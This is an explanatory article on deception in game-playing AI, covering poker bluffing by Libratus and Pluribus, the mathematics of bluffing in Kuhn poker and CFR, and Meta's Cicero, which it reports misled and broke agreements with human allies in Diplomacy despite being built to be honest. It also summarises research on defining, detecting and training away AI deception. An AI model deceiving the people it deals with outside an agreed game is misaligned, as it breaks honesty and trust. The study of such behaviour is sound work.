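# Deception in game-playing AI: bluffing in poker programs and betrayal in Diplomacy agents

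## What counts as deception in a game, and where it could come from

Deception in game-playing AI is play in which a program gains by leading an opponent or ally to a false belief. The best-known cases come from poker and the board game Diplomacy. The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus both bluffed. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at the two-player game in 2017, and its successor Pluribus beat them at six-player tables in 2019. In Diplomacy, Meta's program Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Cicero, reports that it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game in an online league. Cicero was built to be largely honest, yet it misled some of its allies and broke agreements with them.

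"Bluffing is not really programmed in," one of Libratus's developers told Fortune (2017). The algorithm took the rules of the game as input and produced a strategy that included bluffs. Cicero's developers tried to prevent deception, but it occurred anyway.

### The two games

Both poker programs played no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. On their turn, a player may fold (give up the hand and any chips already bet), match the current bet, or raise it. If everyone else folds, the last player left takes the pot without showing any cards. A player can therefore bluff by betting with a weak hand in the hope that players with better hands will fold.

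Game theorists call poker an imperfect-information game because players hold information hidden from one another. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, since one player's gain equals the other's loss. Talk is worthless in such a game, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, so players can mislead each other only through their bets.

Diplomacy is mostly a game of negotiation. Seven players, each running a European power on the eve of the First World War, move armies and fleets over a map to capture territories called supply centres. A player who controls 18 of the 34 wins. Each turn begins with a period when any two players can exchange private messages about anything. All seven then reveal their orders simultaneously, and no agreement is binding. A unit can lend its strength to another player's unit, and because the powers start out roughly balanced, a player who persuades nobody to help will not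 get far. But only one player can win outright, so alliances tend to end in betrayal, and players must earn the trust of people who have good reason to distrust them.

### Four things that go by one name

Deception here means behaviour that leads another player to a false belief from which the deceiver benefits. People use the word for at least four kinds of conduct in these games, and each requires different evidence to establish.

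A poker bluff misleads without words. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019), an economist's attempt to define these terms exactly, treats poker as the standard case. A large bet is an indirect statement about the player's hand, but no language fixes what it means, so a player can bluff without lying.

A lie is a statement that does not match what the speaker believes or plans when making it. If a Diplomacy player warns Turkey of a coming Russian attack without having heard of one, the warning is a lie even if Turkey ignores it. Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes what the speaker knows to be true. A lie therefore need not deceive anyone. For example, buyers who know that sellers exaggerate will discount the exaggeration and end up with accurate beliefs.

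A broken commitment is a stated action that the speaker then does not take, whatever the reason. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of Cicero's play, scores this automatically, giving 1 if the promised move is missing from the player's final orders and 0 otherwise. In its main example, Germany agrees with England to move a fleet to Sweden, then moves it to Denmark to hold off France without telling England. Germany may have been sincere when it agreed, but Wongkamjan and colleagues still class the episode as deception because England may have acted on what it heard. They grant that a broken commitment can also be an honest mistake, and they note that some top players deceive without saying anything untrue.

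Now suppose Germany agreed to go to Sweden when it had already decided to attack England in Norway. This is premeditated deception, a promise that the speaker already plans to break when making it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, separates it from later betrayal by setting two requirements for an honest commitment: the speaker must mean it at the time, and must then keep it. The final orders look the same whichever requirement a player failed, so telling the two apart takes a record of the player's plan when the promise was made. Wongkamjan and colleagues needed such records to measure persuasion, and had to ask their human players to write down intended moves. They could read Cicero's plan directly from the program, which computes one before it writes a message. Premeditated deception, the strongest accusation against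 Cicero, can therefore be checked against its logs.

### Whether a deceiver must intend it

Park and colleagues say a system deceives when it systematically induces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. It must show a regular pattern of behaviour that can be explained as pursuing that outcome, but they leave open whether it has beliefs or goals. This definition is sensible for someone worried about harm, since the victim is equally misled either way.

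Most philosophers think deception requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under the traditional definition of lying, the speaker must also intend the listener to believe the untruth. But some philosophers hold that a person can deceive by accident, and others define lying as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information.

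Can a program meet the stricter standard? Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a way to check in 2023, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it with a small worked game. They describe a game as a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows for what influences what, and define every mental term by how an agent would act if things were different:

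- An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false.
- An agent *intends* an outcome if the outcome is its reason for preferring one policy to another. If the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the agent would be content with the alternative.
- An agent S *deceives* an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

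In their example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. After seeing this, T decides whether to attack, and scores only by attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. S earns 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. If S plays honestly, a weak S retreats, is attacked and earns 1. If S defends whatever its type, a weak S earns 2, because T still sees a 90% chance that S is strong and does not attack.

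We can tell that T believes a weak S is strong because T would have attacked if it had known the truth. To test whether S intended this, we can fix T so that it never attacks. A weak S then does better by retreating (3) than by defending (2), so it would go back to the honest policy. S was therefore defending to keep T away, and all the conditions for deception hold.

This test doesn't require examining the agent's internals, so a poker program could pass it. But Sahbane and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The training process that fills a table of moves would adapt in this way, but the finished table would not. Whether a fixed strategy can intend a bluff may therefore depend on whether its training counts as part of the agent.

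### Bluffing by agreed rules

One might object that a bluff between good players fools nobody. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an equilibrium, each player has correct expectations of how the others play. Sobel quotes three other economists who conclude that false beliefs have no place in such an analysis.

Sobel disagrees, and a small example of the numbers shows why. Say that a player always bets big with strong hands and sometimes with weak ones, so that a quarter of the big bets are bluffs, and that the opponent knows this. Facing a big bet, the opponent puts a probability of 1/4 on a weak hand. Over many hands that is exactly right. On a hand where the player is in fact bluffing, it leaves the opponent three-quarters sure of something false, when declining to bet would have given the weakness away. Sobel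 calls a message deceptive when another available message would have left the receiver nearer the truth. Formally, the belief after message *m* is a mixture of the belief after some other message *n* and a belief ρ that gives the truth no weight:

μ(·|*m*) = *p* μ(·|*n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ, with *p* < 1.

Here *m* is the bet, *n* is declining to bet, ρ is certainty that the hand is strong, and *p* is 1/4. The opponent is right on average but misled on this hand, which seems the better description of what happens in poker.

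Whether players consent to deception is a separate question. The psychologist Paul Ekman argues that a bluff in poker is not a lie because the rules give players notice that deception will occur. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that one cannot lie to a person who has agreed to hear untruths. Thomas Carson, a contemporary philosopher, holds that a lie requires a setting in which the speaker vouches for the truth of the words, so two hardened negotiators who both expect false claims about their final price do not lie by making them. *The Moral Poker Face*, a paper on the ethics of bluffing, calls the bluff nothing more than a type of deception, but one that poker permits and sometimes demands. These positions are compatible, since a bluff can be deception without being a lie or wronging anybody.

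Diplomacy fits the consent argument less well. All players know that others may break their word. But a player who asks an ally to leave a border undefended is inviting that ally to rely on a specific promise, and the promise is useless to the player unless the ally relies on it. Sobel makes the related point that a listener who ignores every message cannot be deceived.

### Four places it could come from

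A program's bluff or false promise has at least four possible origins, and a single move can have more than one.

The simplest possible source of deception is the game itself, its rules and payoffs. "The computer can't win at poker if it can't bluff," Frank Pfenning of Carnegie Mellon said in the university's announcement of Libratus's victory, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. If he is right, any method that produces strong poker will produce bluffs.

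The training objective, the quantity that training pushes a program to increase, can differ from the payoff of the game. When Sahbane and colleagues optimised S for its payoffs with no safeguard, it learned the deceptive policy. When they cut the link between S's move and T's decision during training, leaving the game's payoffs alone, S learned the honest one. But in a second game, where S could score only by influencing T, the same cut left S with nothing to learn. A different safeguard, which rejected any policy that failed the deception test, kept S honest in both games and let it score as well as an honest player could. These are toy problems that can be solved on paper, but they show that the same game can produce a deceptive or an honest player depending on what training rewards.

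A third possible source is human data, because a program that imitates people can learn their deceptions without being rewarded for deceiving. Cicero's developers had 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games of Diplomacy, written by people who were often trying to trick one another. They trained one component, which infers the plan behind a message, only on exchanges in which an automatic lie detector found no lie about the player's orders.

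The last possible source is run-time search, in which the program computes the consequences of possible actions during play before choosing one. Some writers think this is where the danger of AI deception lies, because a machine that looks ahead could find that trickery is useful.

That view is easy to muddle because people use "search" for two different processes, and Libratus carried out both. Before play began, it solved a simplified version of the whole game, as Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The result, which they call the blueprint, was an approximate equilibrium. In poker an equilibrium is normally a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as a sensible player of rock-paper-scissors does. A blueprint is a stored policy, meaning a strategy that is fixed before play, as a table or a neural network, and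 consulted without looking ahead. When a hand reached its later stages, Libratus built a more detailed model of that part of the game and solved it on the spot. Only this second step is run-time search. Pluribus followed a similar pattern, looking just a few moves ahead during play, as its developers at Facebook AI explain. So saying that Libratus "searched and found the bluff" could refer to months of computation before the match or to seconds of computation during a hand.

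Programs that compute a strategy before play often do so through self-play, improving by playing against copies of themselves. Pluribus's blueprint strategy came from self-play without any human games, according to the developers' paper, as quoted in the forum post *Let's Read*. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves, certain self-play methods approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee does not extend to Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a program that was superhuman at a two-player version did poorly with several human players, because it had never learned what human allies expect. For this reason, Cicero needed human data, and its deceptions are harder to trace to a single cause than a poker program's.

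If bluffing comes from run-time search, a program that plays only from a stored policy should not bluff. If it comes from human data, a program trained without human games should not bluff. If it comes from the game itself, both programs should still bluff.

### What "unprompted" can mean

Reports of AI deception often say that nobody asked for it. This can mean that no programmer wrote a rule telling the system to deceive, which is true of Libratus and Pluribus. Cicero's developers went further and had it base its messages on the move it actually planned to make that turn.

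It can also mean that the system had no example to copy. Libratus fits this sense too, because its techniques "do not use expert domain knowledge or human data", according to Brown and Sandholm, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University. Cicero does not, because it was trained on messages from human players.

The strongest meaning is that the system had no incentive to deceive. Poker doesn't meet that standard if Pfenning is right that a program has to bluff to win. Arithmetic shows that bluffing can help a player even in a game with only three cards.

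## A three-card poker game in which the best strategy bluffs

Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), cut poker down to a game small enough to solve completely. The deck has only a jack (J), a queen (Q) and a king (K). Two players each put one chip, the ante, into the pot and draw a card, and neither sees the third. The first player may check (pass without betting) or bet one more chip. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses the ante or calls by matching the chip. After a check, the second player may also check or may bet, in which case the first player must fold or call. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card takes the pot. Every hand ends with one player winning one or two chips from the other.

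A player with K should call any bet, since K cannot lose, and a player with J should never call, since J cannot win. Opening with a bet on Q gains nothing, because an opponent with J will fold and one with K will call. The hard decisions are whether to bet with J and whether to call with Q.

### Finding the bluff by indifference

Suppose the first player opens with a bet only when holding K. A second player with Q will soon fold to every bet, so the first player should start betting J as well, to win the pot when the second player folds Q. But if the first player bets every J, the second player should call every time with Q. The first player must therefore bet J only some of the time, and the second must call with Q only some of the time. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, find the right proportions using what they call the principle of indifference. Each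 player mixes actions so that the other does equally well with either choice.

Take the second player first, holding Q and facing a bet. The pot contains three chips (two antes and the bet), and calling costs one. If the bettor has J with probability *q*, a call earns on average

3*q* − (1 − *q*),

which is zero when *q* = 1/4. The first player must therefore bet J once for every three bets with K. If J turns up more often than that, Q should always call, and if less often, Q should always fold.

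Now take the first player, holding J. The ante is as good as lost, because J loses if it checks. The second player has K half the time and calls, so the bluff costs a chip. The other half of the time the second player has Q, and calls with some probability *c*. A fold wins the two chips in the pot and a call loses one, so the bluff earns on average

½[2(1 − *c*) − *c*] − ½,

which is zero when *c* = 1/3. If Q calls less often than one time in three, the first player should bet every J. If Q calls more often, the first player should never bet J.

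The same reasoning covers the other half of the game, where the first player checks and the second player may bet. The second player always bets K there, so J must bet one time in three to keep the ratio at one to three. Kuhn found that all the equilibria form a single family, with one free number α between 0 and 1/3:

| Decision | J | Q | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens with a bet | α | 0 | 3α |
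| First player checks, then calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls an opening bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first player can choose α freely because K earns the same by betting as by checking. Either way it wins an extra chip equally often, since a second player holding Q calls a bet a third of the time and one holding J bluffs after a check a third of the time. At α = 0 the first player never opens with a bet and always checks K as a trap. At α = 1/3 the first player bets every K and a third of the jacks. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of programs that learn to take advantage of weak opponents, uses this last strategy as its model of equilibrium play. As α rises, the first player checks K less often and so has to call more often with Q to stop the second player from bluffing too much.

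The second player's equilibrium strategy is fixed and includes betting J a third of the time after a check. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) counts both the bluffs and the traps as elements of deceptive behaviour. By Sobel's measure, the opening bluff deceives a player holding Q, who would have thought J more likely than K if the first player had checked.

### What the bluff is worth

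The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Every strategy in the family gives this value, so checking the simplest case, α = 0, is enough. There are six equally likely deals.

With J, the first player loses one chip against either card, for a total of −2 over two deals. With Q, calling and folding are equally good, so we can assume that the first player folds to every bet. If the second player has J, they bluff a third of the time and take the pot, so the deal is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to the first player. If the second player has K, the first player loses one chip, so the two deals with Q total −2/3. With K, the first player wins one chip against Q. Against J, the first player wins two chips when the second player bluffs and one otherwise, an average of 4/3, so the two deals with K total 7/3. The sum over all six deals is −2 − 2/3 + 7/3 = −1/3, so the first player's average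 result is −1/18 of a chip per deal.

Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to the first player's having to take the initiative. But the second player's edge also depends on bluffing. If we remove every strategy in which the second player bets J from Kuhn's payoff table and solve the game again, the value to the first player rises from −1/18 to +1/18. The first player can now safely fold Q to every bet, because the second player would bet only with K. A second player who never bluffs therefore has a losing position, however well they play otherwise. Pfenning's remark that a computer can't win at poker without bluffing is literally true of the second player here. The first player can give up bluffing without reducing their expected payoff by checking every hand.

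### Von Neumann's earlier model

John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded modern game theory, found bluffing in the mathematics of poker before Kuhn did. He was a keen poker player, according to Siegfried's *A Beautiful Math* (2006). In 1928 he published a proof that every two-person zero-sum game has a best strategy for each side. His 1944 book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, applied the theory to a model of poker with many possible hands.

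Each player's hand in this model is a random number between 0 and 1. Both players ante one chip. The first player may bet a fixed amount, and the second player may then call or fold. If the first player checks, the higher hand wins the antes at once. Ferguson and Ferguson give the solution when the bet equals the two chips already in the pot. The first player bets with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and checks everything in between. The second player calls with hands above 5/9. The first player bluffs once for every two bets with a strong hand, because a caller risks two chips to win four. When both play optimally, the first player wins an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

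A player should bluff with the very worst hands and check with middling ones. A bluffer expects to lose to any caller, so it hardly matters how bad the hand is. It matters when the player checks, because a middling hand sometimes wins the showdown.

The players don't randomize in this solution. The first player always bets a hand of 0.05 and always checks a hand of 0.3, so the randomness comes from the deal. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this depends on having only one bet size. With many bet sizes, the original equilibrium no longer holds, but there is a modified one in which low hands bluff at random.

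### An algorithm that arrives at the bluff

Kuhn solved his game by working out which strategies a sensible player would discard. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which needs no such reasoning, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). They designed it for poker games far too large to solve by hand.

CFR builds on a simpler rule called regret matching, which Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain with rock-paper-scissors. You play rock against paper and lose a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so your regret is 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors. Next time, you choose in proportion to these regrets: paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose you play scissors and meet rock.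 You add a regret of 1 for rock and 2 for paper, which brings the totals to 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and you play them next with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. In general, if *R*(*a*) is the total regret for action *a* so far, the rule is

probability of *a* = *R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*b*),

where *R*⁺ replaces a negative total with zero and the sum runs over all the available actions. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

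To extend this to poker, CFR keeps a separate table of regrets for every situation that a player can distinguish. Kuhn's game has 12 such situations, each defined by the player's own card and the betting so far. A player cannot see the other card, so the two deals that differ only in that card share one table. The algorithm goes through the whole game repeatedly, works out what each action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy, and updates the regrets. It weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation if the player were trying to get there, which is why the regret is called counterfactual.

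Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decisions, so reducing each of these is enough to limit the total. They also used a known result that, in two-player zero-sum games, if both players' average regret falls below a small number ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε.

This example shows how the method handles one decision, the first player's opening move with J. Both players start by choosing at random at every decision, and both update after each round. Payoffs are in chips, averaged over the two cards the opponent might hold. The example leaves out the weights, which are always the same because the opponent makes no choice before the opening move.

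| Round | Probability of betting J | Payoff of betting | Payoff of checking | Total regret, bet | Total regret, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 3/8 | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.25 | 1 |

In round 1, the opponent plays at random and folds to half of all bets, even with K. A bet with J therefore wins one chip half the time and loses two otherwise, an average of −0.5. Checking does worse, because the first player also plays at random and sometimes calls a bet with J. Choosing each action half the time earns −0.875 on average, so the regret for betting is −0.5 + 0.875 = 0.375. Betting is the only action with positive regret, so the first player bets every J in round 2.

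By then the second player's regrets have changed too, and it now always calls with Q and K, which was profitable against random bets. A bluff therefore loses two chips. Checking loses only one, because the first player has stopped calling with J. The regret for checking rises by 1, to 0.625, and regret matching cuts the probability of bluffing to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.625) = 3/8. One more losing round reduces it to zero.

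Once the first player no longer bets J, a second player with Q who calls an opening bet always faces K. Regret for not folding builds up, and by round 11 the second player has stopped calling with Q. A bluff would now win one chip against Q and lose two against K, an average of −0.5, which is better than the certain loss of one chip from checking. The total regret for betting J rises by half a chip a round until it becomes positive, and in round 24 the first player starts bluffing again.

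The strategy keeps swinging like this from round to round, but its average over all rounds approaches equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot say the most common misunderstanding about CFR is to think that the final strategy does. Kuhn proved that the second player has only one equilibrium strategy, so CFR's average for that player must approach it, including the bet with J one time in three after a check. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), CFR took no more than 930 rounds of Kuhn poker to bring exploitability, the most that a perfect opponent could gain against the strategy, below 0.01. A faster variant called CFR+ took no more than 340.

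Neller and Lanctot's published program for the game contains three numbered cards, two actions (pass and bet), the rules for when a hand ends, and the payoffs. It has no records of human play and no instruction to bluff. But one payoff rule gives a chip to a player whose opponent passes after a bet, without comparing the cards. This rule makes a successful bluff profitable, and CFR finds the profit by calculating what each action would have earned.

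The method also works on larger games. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) ran CFR for ten billion rounds on von Neumann's model and obtained a calling strategy that satisfied the equilibrium condition, but not the one that best exploits an opponent's mistakes. Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and about 1.6 trillion game states. After two billion rounds, a perfect opponent confined to the same simplified game could have won only about two thousandths of a small bet per hand against their strategy. To save time, they sampled hands in each round instead of working through every deal, an approach that Libratus later took much further.

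### Changing the game

The simplest change to Kuhn's rules that removes the bluff is to turn the cards face up. Siegfried compares games of perfect information, such as chess, to poker played this way. If the first player bets with J, a second player with Q can see the J and will call, so the bluff loses two chips instead of one. With best play, the player with the higher card wins exactly one chip on every deal, and neither side gains on average. The players' interests are as opposed as before, but neither can mislead the other about the cards.

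Hidden cards alone do not make bluffing profitable. Suppose the cards are still hidden, but both players receive a chip when the higher card takes the pot and nothing otherwise. If a player bets with J and a player holding Q folds, neither receives a chip. Both would receive a chip every hand if they always checked, so bluffing can never earn more than checking. Diplomacy lies between this game and Kuhn poker because allies can share gains but not the final win.

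Kuhn also varied the size of the bet and found that optimal play may not include bluffing, even when cards are hidden and the players' interests are opposed. Suppose the ante is one chip and the bet is two. If the first player bluffs with J, the opponent has K half the time and calls, winning two chips from the bluffer beyond the ante. The other half of the time the opponent has Q, and even if they always fold it, the bluff wins only the two chips in the pot. The bluff therefore breaks even at best, and with any larger bet it loses. In Kuhn's solution for bets of at least twice the ante, the first player checks every card, the second player bets only K, and the value of the game is zero. When the bet is smaller than the ante, both players have to bluff, and each has only one optimal strategy.

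The last change is to play against someone who calls every bet. Betting with J then always loses two chips, while checking with J loses at most one, so the best reply is to bet every K and never bluff. An equilibrium strategy worked out in advance does not adjust to this opponent. With α = 1/3, it would still bet a third of its jacks, and the opponent would call every time. It would not lose overall, because the opponent also loses an extra chip by calling its kings. But it would win less than the best reply would, and *AlphaExploitem* is about training programs to win the difference.

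Regret matching can learn either to exploit a particular opponent or to play an equilibrium strategy. In Neller and Lanctot's first example, only one side learns, while the other plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The learner's average strategy approaches the best reply, always playing paper. If both sides learn, their average strategies approach the equilibrium, in which each plays all three moves equally often. Similarly, CFR learns to bluff when trained against itself, but would learn not to bluff against a fixed opponent who never folds.

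Some methods fail to find a bluff even when it would be profitable. If we stopped the calculation above after three rounds and kept the latest strategy, the first player would never bet J, whereas the average strategy over those rounds bets J well over half the time. A program that copied cautious people who never bluff would not bluff either. A search program that analyzes each possible deal as if both players could see the cards will find that an opponent with Q always calls, so it will never bet J.

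## Libratus: bluffing in two-player poker

CFR solves Kuhn's game in a few hundred rounds because it can work through every deal and decision each time. Libratus played a version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in which both players start each hand with $20,000 and can bet any whole number of dollars. That game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for even one pass. Two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which other researchers had nearly solved by 2015, has about 10¹³.

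Libratus computed its blueprint for a much smaller game and used search during play to refine the later betting rounds. Each night, a third component repaired places in the blueprint that opponents had probed that day.

### The blueprint

Brown and Sandholm shrank the game in two ways. They included only some bet sizes, mostly simple fractions and multiples of the pot, because a bet of $101 is hardly different from a bet of $100. They also sorted similar hands into groups and gave each group a single strategy. The first two betting rounds were small enough to need no grouping. In the third round they sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth they sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. The reduced game had about 10¹² decision points.

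Libratus solved the smaller game with Monte Carlo CFR, which samples hands at random instead of working through all of them. The program plays simulated hands against itself, with one side as the learner in each hand. At each of its decisions, the learner tries every action to see what each would earn. The other side picks a single action at random, with probabilities that depend on its regrets so far. The learner then updates its regrets, and the two sides swap roles for the next hand.

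Bluffs arise in the blueprint as they did in the three-card game, without any step in the procedure that refers to bluffing. When the opponent folds too often, the program accumulates regret for not betting its worthless hands, so it bets them more often.

In roughly the second half of the run, the program mostly skipped actions that had done very badly, which made it about three times as fast. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus*, a short 2017 conference paper, that the blueprint still took about 6 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour).

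### Why part of a hand cannot be solved alone

A strategy that treats 1,900 different hands alike is too crude for the last betting round against experts. A chess program can improve on a rough plan by analysing the current position without considering how the game reached it. This doesn't work in poker, and Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a game they call Coin Toss to show why in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

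A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. That player can sell the coin, which on average earns 50 cents if it landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. Otherwise the first player plays on, and the second player guesses how the coin landed. The first player loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

If the second player always guesses heads, the first player can sell heads for 50 cents and play on with tails to win a dollar, averaging 75 cents. If the second player always guesses tails, the first player can play on with heads to win a dollar and sell tails at a 50-cent loss, averaging 25 cents. The second player does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. Playing on with heads then earns 3/4 − 1/4 = 50 cents, and playing on with tails earns 1/4 − 3/4 = −50 cents. Selling earns the same amounts, so the first player averages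 zero.

If the two sale values are swapped, so that tails is the lucky side, the second player should guess heads three-quarters of the time. The coin, the choices and the payoffs for guessing are the same as before, but the first player has a different reason for having reached this point. Similarly, the chance that a large bet on the last card is a bluff depends on what the bettor could have earned by playing each possible hand differently.

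### Solving the later rounds during play

Poker researchers call the part of the game that remains after a given series of bets and shared cards a subgame. Earlier programs that solved subgames during play assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point, a method Brown and Sandholm call unsafe. Suppose the blueprint for Coin Toss has the first player play on with three-quarters of heads and half of tails. Heads then make up 60% of the coins the second player has to guess, so a second player who relies on this figure always guesses heads. But the first player can ignore the blueprint, sell every heads and play on with every tails.

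The safe method adds a choice at the start of the subgame. With each possible hand, the opponent can enter the subgame or take a fixed payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. If a new strategy does well against most hands but gives too much away to one, the opponent can profit by entering with that hand, so that strategy will not be the solution. Libratus solves this enlarged game with CFR+ and plays the resulting strategy. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimates are wrong by at most Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above that of the best strategy that changes only the subgames.

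The program can also defend less carefully against hands that the opponent should already have folded. For example, a sensible player immediately folds a 2 and a 7 of different suits, the worst starting hand. An opponent who keeps it loses money on average by doing so. The program adds that expected loss to the fixed payment for the hand, which lets it defend better against hands the opponent is likely to hold.

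Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on simplified poker games, where they could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. They measured this in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/game), the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. In a game with two betting rounds, a perfect opponent could win 41 mbb/game against the strategy computed in advance. Unsafe solving raised this to 397, and safe solving lowered it to 9.8. In a game with three rounds, the methods did about equally well, with unsafe solving lowering the figure from 346 to 79 and safe solving lowering it to 73. Because unsafe solving often works and needs less preparation, Libratus used it once per hand, on first reaching the third betting round, and used safe solving after that. The proof therefore does not cover all of its play in the later rounds.

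Libratus also re-solved the rest of the hand whenever the opponent bet. Earlier programs rounded an unfamiliar bet to a size they knew, so they might treat $150 as $100 or $200. In another test game, a perfect opponent could win 1,465 mbb/game from a program that rounded bets and 119 from one that re-solved the game. From the third round on, Libratus treated every hand separately. It also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a new random amount of up to 8% each hand, so its opponents had to keep adapting.

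### Overnight repairs

In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded its opponents' bets. If a player opened with 2.75 times the big blind, Libratus responded as if the bet were 3 times the big blind. Noam Brown gave this example to Pempus soon after the match, in the *Card Player* interview *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*. Each night, an algorithm chose three bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them, and Libratus used the ones that were ready by morning.

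Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that some of the professionals suspected the program was adapting to their individual styles. Brown told Pempus that they all faced the same program. He and Sandholm avoided modelling opponents because a program that changes its play to exploit an opponent's habits can be exploited in turn. One kind of repair did come close to opponent modelling. It assumed that the opponent would use only the new bet size, so Libratus applied it only against players who used that size most of the time.

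Brown and Sandholm, answering questions on Reddit as No-Limit-AI (2017) in *Science AMA Series*, said that Libratus never looked at its opponents' cards, even after a showdown. It therefore had no record of who tended to fall for a bluff. It would have kept bluffing against someone who called every bet, as an equilibrium strategy does in Kuhn poker.

### The match

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh against Dong Kim, Jimmy Chou, Daniel McAulay and Jason Les, all specialists in the two-player game. The four shared $200,000 in prize money, most of it divided according to their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, about $15 a hand with a big blind of $100, and beat each of them individually. If we treat the hands as independent, the probability of a win this large by luck is about 0.0002.

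The match was close at first, and after six days the professionals were within $50,000 of the lead. They studied records of the hands every night and came to think that Libratus responded badly to re-raises of a certain size. So they spent a day re-raising with almost every hand, and lost heavily. Brown thinks the apparent weakness was only noise in the hands they had seen. He told Pempus they were right that Libratus responded badly to some opening bets, but that the overnight repairs fixed this.

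According to No-Limit-AI, people usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. Sandholm told Engadget that such bets are considered bad in poker books and folk wisdom. Les told an interviewer that Libratus would typically bet its remaining $19,000 when there was about $2,000 in the pot, GeekWire (2017) reports. Halfway through the match, Kim said it was as if the program "could see my cards", according to Nautilus.

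Large bets allow more bluffing. Suppose it is the last round, the pot is *P*, and a player who holds either the best hand or a worthless one bets *B*. The opponent has a middling hand, which beats only a bluff. A call risks *B* to win *P* + *B*, so the opponent does equally well by calling or folding when the proportion of bluffs among the bets is

*q* = *B* / (*P* + 2*B*).

In Kuhn's game, with two chips in the pot and a bet of one, 1/4 of bets can be bluffs. The share rises to 1/3 for a bet the size of the pot, and to 19/40, or nearly half, for a bet of $19,000 into a $2,000 pot. The opponent has to call that last bet only about one time in ten to stop bluffs from being profitable, but each wrong call costs $19,000. These are equilibrium figures for a simple case, and Libratus's actual rate of bluffing may have been different.

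Libratus's strategy depended on more than bet size. Claudico, an earlier program from the same university, lost to professionals in 2015 and was notorious for betting everything into small pots. Brown told Pempus that its huge bets were "imbalanced", whereas Libratus showed "balanced aggression", which he considered key to its victory. That is, Libratus mixed strong hands and bluffs in proportions that opponents could not easily exploit.

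### Which part of the program bluffed

Libratus's bluffs in the first two betting rounds normally came from its blueprint, the strategy it computed before play. Its bluffs in the last two rounds came from a calculation it made during the hand. Both calculations applied forms of CFR to the rules and payoffs of poker, with the program choosing for both sides. The later calculation also depended on the blueprint, which determined which hands Libratus was likely to hold by then and estimated what each opposing hand was worth.

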